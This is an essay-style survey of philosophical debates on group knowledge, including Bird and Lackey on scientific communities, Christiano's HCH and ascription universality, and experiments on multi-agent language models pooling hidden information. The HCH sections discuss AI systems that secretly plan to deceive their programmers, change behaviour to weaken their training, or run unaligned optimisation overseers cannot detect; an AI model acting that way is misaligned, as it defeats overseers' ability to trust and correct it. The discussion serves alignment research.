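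They could accept that both societies know all of Wikipedia, or give up functionalism. They could also add the condition simply because intuition demands it, but they reject this as ad hoc. They prefer to answer that the two societies function differently in their wider settings. The second works alone, while the first is part of a larger, loosely structured group of people who write, edit and read Wikipedia, and this larger group has the knowledge.

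The difference is hard to see, since the second society also depends on Wikipedia's writers for everything it copied. And if the larger group knows every truth in Wikipedia, the explosion of knowledge still occurs, only in that group. Hiller and Randall concede that their answer may be an unstable foundation. If it fails, they can give up functionalism and still hold that groups know things no member is aware of.

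### When most members believe the opposite

Lackey's objection about defeaters begins by adding to Dr N's story, in a passage that Carter quotes. Because nobody remembers the article, many scientists come to believe that d is false. They say so at conferences, and they approve cancer drugs and apply for grants on that assumption. A person's belief that d is false would normally be a rebutting defeater for any knowledge they had of d, so the question is whether the community has lost its knowledge.

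If Bird says that the community has lost its knowledge of d because of its members' beliefs, Lackey raises two problems. First, scientists often disagree with something in the published record, so communities would know much less than people suppose. Second, it would be arbitrary to let members' beliefs destroy the community's knowledge when Bird doesn't require any member's belief to support it.

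If Bird says the community still knows d, he must accept that it knows something it believes to be false. Lackey thinks this would place groups outside the norms of rationality altogether. Bird could avoid the conflict by denying that knowledge requires belief, but Lackey argues that he could not then distinguish knowing from being in a position to know.

Carter has some sympathy with the objection but notes possible replies. Dr N's own mind contributed to the community's knowledge when she made the discovery, so the complaint about arbitrariness must be that no *current* member's mind contributes. The story may also be unrealistic, because if scientists cared enough about d to base cancer treatment on the assumption that d is false, and the article was easy to find, somebody would probably have found it.

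Povich suggests that the article instead defeats the scientists' belief. The process reliabilist Alvin Goldman held that a belief can lose its justification if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led to a different belief. Povich argues that searching its own publications is such a process for a community, much as searching one's memory is for an individual. On this view, the community's belief that d is false is unjustified, and the community still knows d.

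But libraries also contain forgotten articles whose conclusions are false. If Dr N's article can defeat a false belief that all living scientists share, a forgotten article with a false conclusion should be able to defeat a true belief. Povich allows that misleading publications can cancel out accurate ones. This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because publications both support and defeat the community's knowledge, but it raises again the worry that communities know very little. He replies that any plausible account may have to accept this, given how much scientists disagree, and that Lackey's own account may do no better.

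Povich also considers denying that defeaters destroy knowledge. On this view, the community goes wrong by breaking a rule against believing what one doesn't know. It shouldn't believe that d is false, but it still knows d. He points out that scientists seem to follow a similar rule when they retract disputed results.

This identifies a fault in the community, but it doesn't make the claim that the community knows d much more plausible. Bird counts publications as knowledge because of their role in inquiry and action, but here the community is treating patients on the assumption that Dr N's result is false.

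Carter argues that views like Gilbert's, on which a group believes what its members jointly accept, also struggle to explain how groups lose knowledge to defeaters. If a group has only the beliefs that its members have jointly accepted, contrary evidence that they all hold privately may never count against the group's view.

### Lackey's own account

Lackey wants to tie group knowledge to members' minds without treating it as a simple count of what they believe. Nagel (2023), in *New frontiers in epistemic evaluation*, quotes her conditions. A group believes p if and only if a significant percentage of its operative members believe p and their reasons, taken together, are not substantively incoherent. For the belief to be *justified*, three conditions must hold:

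- A significant percentage of the operative members justifiably believe p.
- The reasons for their beliefs form a coherent set when added together.
- If the members disclosed all the relevant evidence and discussed it rationally, this wouldn't produce further evidence that left p insufficiently probable.

Lackey requires members to have justified beliefs mainly because of the case of a tobacco company that refuses to accept the evidence about smoking. Members can't choose what evidence they have seen, so if the company's justification depends on its members' justification, the company can't choose its evidence either.

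The requirement of coherence comes from a case in The Philosophers' Magazine about 99 prison guards. They know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of the guards have good evidence that it is Alan alone, another third that it is Bart alone, and the rest that it is Chris alone. So all 99 justifiably believe that somebody is planning an escape. But 66 justifiably believe that it isn't Alan, 66 that it isn't Bart, and 66 that it isn't Chris. By majority rule, the group believes that somebody is planning an escape, but also that none of the three is, and so that nobody is.

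Lackey avoids the contradiction by denying that the guards as a group justifiably believe that somebody is planning an escape. This denial is a little strange, because that belief is the one thing all 99 agree on, and a prison governor who heard it from all of them would be right to order a search.

Nagel doubts that conflicting reasons prevent group belief. Suppose half of an anti-vaccination group think a vaccine is salt water, and the other half think the disease it prevents is harmless. They all conclude that the vaccine doesn't prevent serious illness, and this shared conclusion explains what the group does and whom it expels. Nagel suggests calling the belief irrational instead of denying that it exists, since individuals also hold beliefs for conflicting reasons.

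She also describes a way to get around the rule about operative members. A tobacco company could add people to its board who have never seen the evidence that smoking is harmful, until the directors who know about it are a small minority. On Lackey's account, the company might then sincerely believe that smoking is harmless, and on some views of evidence it might even be justified. Yet it seems no less responsible for the harm. Lackey's theory relies heavily on judgements about when groups are responsible, but those judgements are a doubtful guide to what groups believe if responsibility can stay the same while belief changes completely.

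Nagel's most direct challenge to the requirement concerns Google. During a conference, she used Google's browser to find a restaurant and its maps to walk there, stayed for about 90 minutes, and used the maps again to return to her hotel. She thinks Google knows where she had dinner, although no significant share of its operative members has any belief about it, and she believes that looking would break the company's privacy standards. But Google has since treated her differently because of where she went. She wouldn't say that Starbucks knows she was there if she paid cash for a coffee, even though an employee met her in person.

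Nagel considers counting systems such as Google Maps as operative members. Hiller and Randall similarly argue that a device can do an operative member's job. Either change would allow many of the cases Lackey wanted to exclude. Lackey could instead insist that Google merely stores and uses data about Nagel's dinner. That is consistent, but makes it harder for her to rely on how people ordinarily talk about what companies know.

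### Between Bird and Lackey

Kallestrup takes a middle position. He thinks some group knowledge is irreducible, so a group can know something its members don't. But he also thinks all group knowledge depends on the members and how they work together.

He supports this with a case from Bird. A physicist sets out to show that p, and a mathematician to prove that if p is true, so is q. They have already written the short final step, which concludes that q. An assistant will publish the paper once both results arrive, and the two researchers have no other contact. When the paper comes out, neither of them knows that q has been proved. Kallestrup thinks the team knows it.

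Kallestrup uses the case to answer Lackey's argument about action. Each researcher acts on something he or she knows by sending a result to the assistant, and they planned in advance how these acts would fit together. The team's publication of q is therefore not accidental, even though neither researcher knows q. Nobody in Dr N's community knows anything that would guide them in the same way, so Kallestrup agrees with Lackey about that case. He adds that if the library burned down, the community would lose the knowledge Bird ascribes to it, but the team would still have its knowledge. He also thinks a whole scientific community is the wrong kind of group to have knowledge, because it lacks a shared goal and defined roles.

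Kallestrup's view is a good description of teams whose members reason and plan together, but it makes the team's knowledge depend on the assistant deliberately drawing the conclusion from the two results. Suppose an email program published the paper automatically when both messages arrived. The researchers would have planned just as carefully and the paper would be just as reliable, but his view seems to imply that the team would not know q unless the program counted as part of somebody's thinking.

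Hiller and Randall could easily account for the email program. They are pluralists about group knowledge, so they think groups can have it in several ways. A company may know something because its directors do, a committee because of a joint commitment, and a ship's crew because of how people and instruments work together. In the case of the missing child, they think the printout itself is the police department's knowledge. On their view, Lackey and Gilbert each describe one kind of group correctly, and their only mistake is to generalise from it.

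They even leave open whether groups have beliefs. Human knowledge may require belief while group knowledge requires only something that does a similar job, just as most mousetraps have a spring but a device without one can still be a mousetrap if it catches mice. Pluralism is hard to refute with a single example, but it settles fewer disputes. Someone who doubts that a printout can be knowledge will ask what it has in common with a director's justified belief, and may find "information that the group is structured to use" too broad an answer.

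In 2025, Khalifa and Goldberg proposed an account without collective subjects, which treats talk of what scientific communities understand as loose talk. They call it fictionalism because such talk can be useful even if no community literally understands anything. On their definition, "the medical community understands how the virus spreads" should convey that at least one member understands this, partly because of social factors associated with the community, and has communicated it in line with the community's norms.

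Khalifa and Goldberg apply this to Copernicus, who in 1543 published his theory that the planets orbit the sun, when most astronomers still thought that everything orbited the earth. Their proposal makes it acceptable to say that the astronomy community understood planetary orbits in 1543, although few of its members were in a position to appreciate this. Many people would call that false. Khalifa and Goldberg reply that people readily say that Copernicus advanced the community's understanding that year, and that it would be arbitrary to accept this sentence and reject the first.

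The proposal doesn't cover laboratories or committees, and Khalifa and Goldberg claim only that it does at least as well as theories with collective subjects. Even if one extended it to knowledge, it would rule out saying that science now knows what Dr N found, because it requires at least one member who knows. It would also rule out saying that the population commission knows its result, since nobody there has ever known it.

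### Which objections survive

Lackey's strongest point is that accessible information isn't enough for group knowledge. Hiller and Randall accept this, and note that Bird himself wrote in 2010 that what matters is whether knowledge can play a role in what a group does. Lackey's argument from action doesn't refute every form of group knowledge without awareness, because groups can arrange in advance to act on results that no member has seen. But Bird's allies still have to show how a result could guide the group, and in Dr N's case they can point only to a search that nobody has made.

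Part of the defeater objection also stands. Povich can explain why members' beliefs and old publications might both matter, but not why a community that acts as if d is false should count as knowing d. Kallestrup's worry that groups would gain knowledge too easily is also unresolved, since nobody in this debate has found a principled boundary between what a group possesses and what it can merely look up.

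None of this establishes Lackey's own requirement that operative members hold the justified belief. One can accept her objections about Dr N and the missing child and still think the police department knows what its system has printed. The museum's unopened file falls between these cases. If the museum had set up its software to take guards named in such files off the roster, one could reasonably say that the museum knew Mara was on duty during the theft. If nothing happens until somebody chooses to open the file, it is more plausible that the museum is only in a position to find out.

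## The dispute of 2018 and 2019 over what a tree of copies understands

In HCH, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2016, a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, and these copies can consult further copies. Each copy is a *node* in the resulting tree. Christiano hoped that HCH would help people build AI systems that are *aligned*, meaning that they try to do what people want. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, argued that the tree could lack good intentions even if the person has them, because it might understand things that no copy in it understands. The following year Christiano tried to define what it would take for a system like HCH to know at least as much as another system.

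### Good intentions in a Chinese Room

Yudkowsky's argument borrows from a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a book of instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he follows the instructions to give answers good enough to convince them that he speaks the language. Searle concludes that a computer can't understand a language merely by running a program, since he has run one and understood nothing. Defenders of the *systems reply* agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system does, including the man, the instructions and his notes. Searle answers that if he memorised everything and did the work in his head, he would be the whole system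 and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Anatoly Mickevich's 1961 Soviet story "The Game" has a crowd in place of the man. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations on numbers from their neighbours and passing on the results. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The philosopher Jack Copeland says of a similar case that the players' failure to understand the language doesn't imply that the whole fails to understand it.

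Yudkowsky, in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), accepts that the Chinese room can understand Chinese, and this worries him. The man inside has his own taste in food, but if the room orders from a Chinese menu, his taste has no influence on the order. Yudkowsky thinks the good intentions of the people in a large tree could be just as powerless. He used the name "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" for a system Christiano had described to him, in which people each work for one day and consult one another by phone, and nobody sees the whole picture. A person's good intentions can guide only what she understands, so if the bureaucracy designs a machine that nobody in it understands, nobody can notice that the machine is dangerous. Letting people depart from their instructions when they see fit doesn't help, because they can't tell when they should.

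The philosopher David Cole had made a related point about Searle's room. If someone asks it in Chinese how tall it is or what it thinks of Mao, the answers won't be Searle's, and his beliefs and personality won't affect them. Cole takes this to suggest that any mind that understands Chinese here is not Searle's. The point also supports Yudkowsky, since a kind man and a cruel one would give the same answers if they followed the same book.

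Yudkowsky argues that a tree of limited people may have to be like this if it is to do anything difficult, though he doesn't think every tree would be. He imagines copies of someone who knows only arithmetic. Each copy runs for a day and could learn algebra only by the end of it. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus and has no simple everyday metaphor. Perhaps they couldn't. If they could, he suspects they would be operating an AI program without understanding it, like a dog trained to work a computer, and their good intentions would have no influence on what the program did.

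### What Christiano conceded

In replies included in the same post, Christiano agrees that these difficulties are real. He says he never relied on the idea that a system of aligned parts must itself be aligned. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when some process within it optimises for the wrong thing, for example by searching for answers that people will approve of and finding ones that fool them. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them in a way that makes them more capable without introducing such optimisation, and then repeat these steps.

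This concedes Yudkowsky's main point about good intentions. Christiano accepts that aligned agents can together carry out unaligned optimisation, and that if they do, "we're back to square one". So even if every node means well, the way the nodes divide and combine their work has to be safe too. They still disagree about whether people can split up difficult thinking without losing control of it, which Christiano wanted to settle by experiment. When a reader accused him of claiming to have removed the pressure towards misalignment, he answered that removing it was a goal. He listed several ways it might arise, including competition between ideas that spread from person to person through the tree.

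One commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought that large teams of scientists who each had a week could plausibly reproduce any human intellectual progress, but that ten million scientists with ten minutes each couldn't match one scientist with a week unless they became "human transistors". In a week, a scientist can spend a day or two learning what others have found and the rest of the time adding to it. In ten minutes she can't catch up, so the group's knowledge would exist only in the pattern of messages, and nobody would understand it well enough to check that it was safe. Another commenter doubted that a week was enough for the hardest problems, because each scientist might spend all of it catching up and then hand over to a successor who did the same.

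Christiano answered that people can divide knowledge as well as work. One person could handle constraint A and another constraint B, while a third reasoned about "the theory that satisfies both". He asked what a person can do with knowledge in her own head that a group can't do when that knowledge is spread among its members.

Christiano himself considered two human abilities that the tree might lack. One was the flash of insight, which the tree might replace by searching through many possible solutions, if it could evaluate them securely. The other was a skill that exists only in the connections of someone's brain and works only when she sees a whole problem at once. A low-bandwidth tree, in which each node sees very little at a time, can't use that skill and would have to relearn it from scratch. Christiano was willing to give up such skills if the tree could eventually learn from data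 to do equally well.

He expected to see, within a year or two, good demonstrations that people could break up tasks like Yudkowsky's. When a reader asked two years later whether they had appeared, he said he thought not. He was happy with the progress on easier questions, but it had been much slower than he had hoped.

### Ascribing beliefs to a program

Suppose people use HCH to check a computer design proposed by another AI system, and the design has a hidden weakness that would let an attacker take over the computer. The check is worth little if the other system knows about the weakness and the tree doesn't. Christiano therefore wanted to define what it means for one system to be better informed than another. He proposed a definition, which he called preliminary, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019).

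The definition requires a way to determine what each system believes. For HCH, or any other system A that answers questions, Christiano treats A's answers as its beliefs. If A answers "probably" when asked whether there are infinitely many twin primes, then A believes that there probably are. He admits that this isn't a general test of belief, since it would fail for someone who was lying or spoke only Spanish. But he wants to rely on A's answers, so beliefs that A can't or won't state are of no use to him.

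The other system could be any computation C, and it might hide its beliefs or be unable to state them, so Christiano allows many ways of ascribing beliefs to it. One can still ask it questions, in whatever code it uses, and either take its answers at face value or infer what beliefs would explain them.

One can also infer C's beliefs from what it seems to be trying to do. An observer who assumes that a chess program wants to win can infer from its moves that it believes a certain line of play favours black. Someone who assumes the program is trying to play like a human would instead ascribe to it beliefs about what humans do.

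The third way is to ask how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose C outputs 1 when given 113327, but would have output 0 if that number had not been prime. One can then say that C "knows" 113327 is prime. A program that outputs 1 for every number wouldn't count as knowing this, because its output doesn't depend on whether the number is prime.

Logically omniscient agents would all know this already, which is a problem because Christiano wants to credit C with having worked it out. To do that, he has to consider what C would have done if a mathematical truth had been false, and he isn't sure that anyone can make this idea precise.

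These methods can ascribe different beliefs to the same program, and Christiano doesn't try to choose between them. He doesn't think there is a single answer even to what a person "really" believes. Instead, A has to compete with the beliefs that *every* reasonable method would ascribe to C. This avoids an objection from one commenter, who pointed out that outputs alone can't determine what an imperfectly rational agent believes. But the requirement then depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Christiano's rough test is that the method of ascription mustn't do the hard work itself. For example, someone who reads the answer to a difficult problem into the cracks in a wall has solved the problem themselves.

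Christiano accepts even silly ascriptions of belief. When a commenter asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about addition, he answered that one may say so, or even that it has beliefs about what pleases God. Arbitrary beliefs are easy to compete with, and C is difficult to match only when it has done work that makes its beliefs accurate. Philosophers who argue about whether a computer file or a scientific community really has beliefs would find this too permissive, but he only needs to ensure that A misses nothing useful.

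### When one set of beliefs dominates another

It would be natural to call one forecaster better informed than another if her estimate of everything is more accurate. But no forecaster could meet this standard. Someone who learns that the barometer has fallen will raise her estimate of the chance of rain, and if the day turns out dry, learning a truth has made that estimate worse. Christiano instead asks whom a third party would trust. In his definition, beliefs 𝔼¹ *dominate* beliefs 𝔼², from the point of view of an observer with beliefs 𝔼, if the following equation holds for every X and Φ of the right kind:

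𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- X is any quantity that has fixed upper and lower limits. It could be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't, in which case an estimate of X is a probability of rain.
- 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² are the two sets of beliefs that the observer is comparing. Each gives an estimate, or expected value, for every quantity, so 𝔼¹[X] is the first forecaster's estimate of X.
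- 𝔼, without a number, gives the observer's own estimates.
- The vertical bar means "given that". What follows it is something the observer has learned.
- Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²) is a piece of information about the two sets of beliefs, such as "the first forecaster's estimate is close to 0.8". Christiano requires Φ to be simple to define and, in technical terms, open in the product topology. Roughly, this means that whenever Φ is true, one could confirm it by checking finitely many estimates to a finite precision.

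The left side is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. The right side is what she then expects the first forecaster's estimate to be. The equation means that these are always the same.

Suppose the first forecaster gives a probability of rain of 0.8 and the second gives 0.3. If the first dominates the second, an observer who learns both numbers must put the probability of rain at 0.8. If the second forecast led her to lower it to 0.7, the first forecaster wouldn't dominate the second, because the second would have given her useful information that the first had missed. She still expects it to stay dry on a fifth of such days, when the second forecast will be closer to the outcome.

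The equation also applies when the observer knows less. If she learns only that the second forecaster said 0.3, she has to guess what the first one said. If she thinks the first forecaster's estimates average 0.4 on such days, her own estimate must be 0.4. Since Φ can be any suitable information about the two forecasters, nothing she could learn about the second would improve on the first forecaster's estimate.

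Christiano compared beliefs because, he wrote, "I have no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". But the observer's trust still depends on something like justification. If one program tests 113327 for factors and reports that it is prime, and another gives the same answer only because its author guessed it and wrote it into the code, an observer could trust the first but not the second. The second program's answer is as much a guess as that of the guard who drew Mara's name from a hat.

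### Universality and the observer

For a given observer, a system *epistemically dominates* a computation if the beliefs the system states when asked dominate those that any reasonable method would ascribe to the computation. No single system can do this for every computation, because some computations will always be more sophisticated than it is. Christiano therefore considers a family of question-answering systems, with a system A[C] for each computation C. A[C] grows with the complexity of C and may also be able to inspect C. The family is *ascription universal* if A[C] epistemically dominates C for every computation C.

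A universal system needs to know only what C has worked out, whereas the "wise man" of distributed knowledge knows every consequence of C's information. The system must also be able to state this knowledge in answer to a question, which distributed knowledge doesn't require.

This gives Christiano a further answer to the worry about human transistors. If people in a tree unknowingly ran a harmful program between them, that program would be a computation to which one could ascribe beliefs. Christiano expected that competing ideas within a large enough group of people might produce something of this kind, and he wanted universal systems to dominate it too. A larger tree that did so would know what the program was doing, even if the people running it didn't. However, defining this condition doesn't show that any tree can meet it.

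Whether a system is universal depends on who is judging. The system has to know everything the observer knows, because otherwise she wouldn't adopt its estimates. One commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* gave the example of a random number the observer has just thought of. No system could know it, so no system would dominate anything from her point of view. The commenter suggested requiring only that once the observer knows A's estimate of X, further information about A and C doesn't change her own estimate.

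Christiano replied with a counterexample, which can be illustrated with two locked boxes. The observer knows that she owns the left one. An expert knows that the left box contains £100 and the right one £300, but not which is hers, so he estimates that she owns £200. If she then learns his estimate for the left box, she will change her own estimate to £100. The suggested condition fails, although the expert lacked only a fact that she already had.

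The dependence on the observer is awkward for HCH in particular. Christiano thought that the people in the tree might have to see only small, safe inputs, because arbitrarily complicated ones could make them behave badly. But people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a lot at once. A tree that can't use that knowledge won't be universal from the point of view of an ordinary person who can. One could judge the tree from a more limited point of view instead, but then someone has to decide whether it is good enough, and Christiano recognised that this risks begging the question.

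He argued that an observer's trust is still worth having. People worry about AI because they expect that something might go badly wrong, and if an observer has no reason to expect a system to be tricked, that reason for worry is gone, even though the system might still be tricked. He hoped that a better definition would not depend on an observer, probably by saying directly what makes a belief justified. But he noted that philosophers had long worked on very similar problems without the kind of progress he needed, and he saw no immediate way forward.

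### Ramanujan's theorems

In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), the alignment researcher Alex Zhu tested the idea on the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced nearly 3,900 results in a short life, often in flashes of insight that he credited to a goddess. In one story, a friend gave him a puzzle about a street with between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1, in which the numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the whole class of such problems at once. He said he had known immediately that the answer was a continued fraction, had asked himself which one, and "the answer came to my mind".

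A tree is well suited to checking an answer to the original puzzle. If someone suggests house 204 in a street of 288, one copy can add up the numbers from 1 to 203, another can add those from 205 to 288, and both will get 20,706. Copies could even find this answer by trying every street. It is less clear that they could find the continued fraction. Zhu accepts that people can verify Ramanujan's results by explicit reasoning, since mathematicians have verified most of them, but he sees no reason to think explicit reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them. If HCH is universal, it should be able to match an AI theorem-prover that reasons as Ramanujan did.

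A commenter guessed that HCH would have to take the theorem-prover apart, find out why it worked, and reason in the same way. Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. One of his targets was for a version of HCH with a budget of kn, where the budget limits the tree's total work and k is a fixed number, to dominate the same version with a budget of n. If k were 10, a computation of a million steps would require a tree with ten million. But the commenter pointed out that understanding an opaque program might require new mathematical theory, and that the number of steps needed could grow much faster than the program's running time. If it grew with the square of the running time, a program that ran for a million steps would require a tree with a trillion, and the commenter thought it might grow faster than any fixed power.

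Christiano's account suggests the tree could sometimes avoid this work. He thinks a universal system can infer from a method of reasoning's record that the method succeeds, without knowing why. A tree that had verified hundreds of the theorem-prover's results would have good reason to trust the next one, much as a process reliabilist would. This is a good answer if all that matters is which theorems are true.

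A program's beliefs are less helpful when they never appear among the answers one can check. In one of Christiano's examples, a program predicts whether the stock market will rise by filling in a large table of numbers. One entry is the prediction, which anyone can compare with what the market does. The other entries may contain accurate beliefs about many things, but the tree has to discover what each entry stands for before it can use them. It could search for an interpretation of the table that fits the facts it already knows. Christiano hoped this search wouldn't be much harder than finding the program, but he called the argument speculative.

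So Zhu's question remains a serious objection to the claim that HCH is universal with a practical amount of resources, though Christiano hadn't made that claim. He thought any realistic version, trained alongside the system it was supposed to understand, would need further ideas he didn't yet have.

### Two definitions

A month after Christiano's post, Hubinger (2019) defined the concept differently in *Nuances with ascription universality*. In his version, a system is ascription universal if its stated beliefs are at least as informative, from our point of view, as the beliefs we could ascribe to it in any other way. A system that secretly planned to deceive its programmers would not qualify, because someone who could examine its reasoning would learn something its answers left out.

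*What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* (2019) points out that this seems to be a different property, since Hubinger's definition concerns whether a system is open about what it believes, while Christiano's concerns whether it knows as much as another system. A streetlight that turns on when it gets dark appears to satisfy Hubinger's definition. When the lamp is on, one can say that the streetlight believes it is dark, and it has no other beliefs to hide. But it would be no use for checking the work of an advanced AI system.

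The two ideas are closer than the example suggests. Hubinger in effect compares a system's stated beliefs with other beliefs one could ascribe to it, whereas Christiano compares them with the beliefs of a different computation. The streetlight passes Hubinger's test because it has so few beliefs to reveal. It would fail Christiano's even if one compared it only with itself, because his equation requires the observer to adopt the system's estimate of every quantity, and a streetlight gives no estimates about prime numbers. Christiano agreed that Hubinger's definition was a bit different from his own and thought it was probably the better approach in the long run, though harder to use in his arguments.

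Hubinger also found a problem with looking for hidden beliefs inside a system. Suppose someone stores every answer a deceptive system would give in a table. The table does no reasoning, so it may have no hidden beliefs, yet it gives the same deceptive answers. Something similar could happen when developers train one AI system to copy the outputs of another. Hubinger concluded that one has to examine both the system and the process that produced it. Christiano agreed, and said that the table would be easy to dominate but the process that wrote it might not be.

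Christiano later used the term "epistemic competitiveness" for a similar idea. In *mundane solutions to exotic problems*, he considers an AI system that changes its behaviour because it believes this will make its training less effective. He argues that a competitive overseer could use the same information to make the training more effective. He had still not settled on a definition, and wrote that he expected to return to the argument with a clearer sense of the term.

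## Experiments up to 2026 with groups that hold information in parts

The two museum guards could work out who was on duty during the theft by talking to each other. Philosophers usually assume that such a conversation would succeed. Psychologists have tested this assumption since the 1980s, and computer scientists now run similar tests on groups of AI systems. In many of these groups, nobody learns the answer, even though the members together have enough information to work it out.

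The standard test is a *hidden profile*, a task whose right answer is clear only when members combine facts that each of them alone knows. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example in which three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't.

| | Incriminating facts | Exonerating facts | Verdict these facts favour |
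|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1 and 2 | 1 | Guilty |
| Second person | 1 and 2 | 2 | Guilty |
| Third person | 1 and 2 | 3 | Guilty |
| All three together | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 | Not guilty |

These people start out worse off than the guards, who had no opinion about Mara, because each has misleading evidence and leans towards the wrong verdict. A vote won't correct this, because all three votes for "guilty" are based on the same two facts. Voting on the premises worked well for Pettit's three employees assuming their errors were independent.

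### Groups of people

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read the full profiles, but in others, each member read only two of A's good points and all four of his bad ones. In one version, every member also read all of B's good points and only one of his bad ones. Together, the four members still had the full profiles, and the experimenters warned them that other members might have different information.

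Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. In the version that favoured B, his support among members rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Pooling may have contributed little even to the few successes, since every group with divided information that chose A included at least two members who had preferred him from the start.

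Stasser and Titus also asked the students to write down what they remembered about the candidates before and after the discussion. Afterwards, the students mainly remembered more of the winner's good points, which most of them had already read. If they had pooled their information, they should have remembered more of his bad points, because each member had read different ones. Stasser and Titus suggest that this happened because a fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that one person knows, and because people tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer.

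A was the best candidate only in the sense that the available information favoured him, so it is debatable whether there was a truth for anyone to know. Other hidden profiles have a correct answer. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts that every member knew beforehand, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts that not every member knew.

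In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden profile studies. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information.

### HiddenBench

Developers often set several copies of a language model to work on a problem together. Each copy, or *agent*, has its own instructions and information and exchanges messages with the others. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested such groups with HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden profile tasks. They designed three tasks and adapted five from experiments with people. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write another 200, and kept the 57 that agents could usually solve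 with all the facts but not with only their own share.

In one task, the four leaders of a village must evacuate it to West City, East Town or North Hill. They all know that West City and East Town have good shelter and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one fact that the others don't, but nobody tells them that their information differs. One leader knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The third leader knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has blocked the truck, which rules out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which the villagers can still reach by car. Each pair of facts works like the guards' two pieces of knowledge, so the leaders have something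 close to distributed knowledge of the answer.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta, and gave three of the tasks to 24 groups of four people. They measured a group's accuracy as the share of its members who picked the right option.

| | Own facts only | After discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
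| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |
| Average of 15 models, all 65 tasks | 8% to 22%, depending on the model | 30.1% | 80.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did best after discussion. One of the smaller versions of GPT-5 gained nothing from discussion, and models that reasoned better alone were not reliably better in groups. The tasks that GPT-4.1 wrote have at least three options, and an agent choosing at random among three would be right a third of the time, which is more often than the average of 30.1%. A correct vote is therefore weak evidence that the agent knows the answer.

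The agents could reason from the facts but were bad at sharing them. On 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made each agent use its first message to state everything it had been told. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Adding an agent that summarised each round helped much less, especially with GPT-4.1, because a summary can't include a fact that no agent has mentioned.

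Groups still often failed when milder measures were tried. In tests on three tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 36.7% when it was told that members might have different information, and 46.7% when it was asked to share everything. Longer discussions didn't reliably help, since accuracy was 23.3% after 15 rounds but 13.3% after 20. Weaker groups tended to agree on an option before the important facts had come up. The standard instructions were to keep each message to one or two sentences, which may have led agents to share less, though that is enough to state a single fact.

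Li and colleagues conclude that larger groups do worse. The improvement from discussion fell from about 35 percentage points in groups of three to less than one point in groups of seven. But groups of six improved more than groups of five, and there were only five tasks for each size above four, so the trend is uncertain.

The HiddenBench groups are in a similar position to the employees of Koscholke's lemonade company, who each hold one piece of a password. Koscholke judges the company by its answers alone. By that standard, most of the HiddenBench groups don't know the answer, although their members' information settles it. Koscholke's employees do better because he stipulates that they pool their pieces successfully. The experiment doesn't refute someone who thinks the groups knew the answer all along, because they can say that the groups failed to use their knowledge, like a student who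 knows a date but can't recall it in an exam.

### Getting agents to share

Li and colleagues raised accuracy with a simple change to the discussion. In the first two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the evidence and voted. On the same 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 4–17% to 73–80% across the three models they tried, though no one told the agents that their facts differed.

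*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate remedy. Before each new message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each option is. A controller, which never answers the question itself, checks how uncertain the agents are, how much they disagree and whether the last message added anything new. It can then ask the agent that disagrees most with the group to challenge the leading answer or explain a disagreement, or ask the agent that has spoken least for new evidence. It can also bring in an agent that has said little.

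On HiddenBench, the best controller, which followed fixed rules, averaged 83% across 12 models, compared with 26% when agents took turns. One of the newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 2026, showed the same pattern, scoring 43% when its agents took turns and 100% with the controller.

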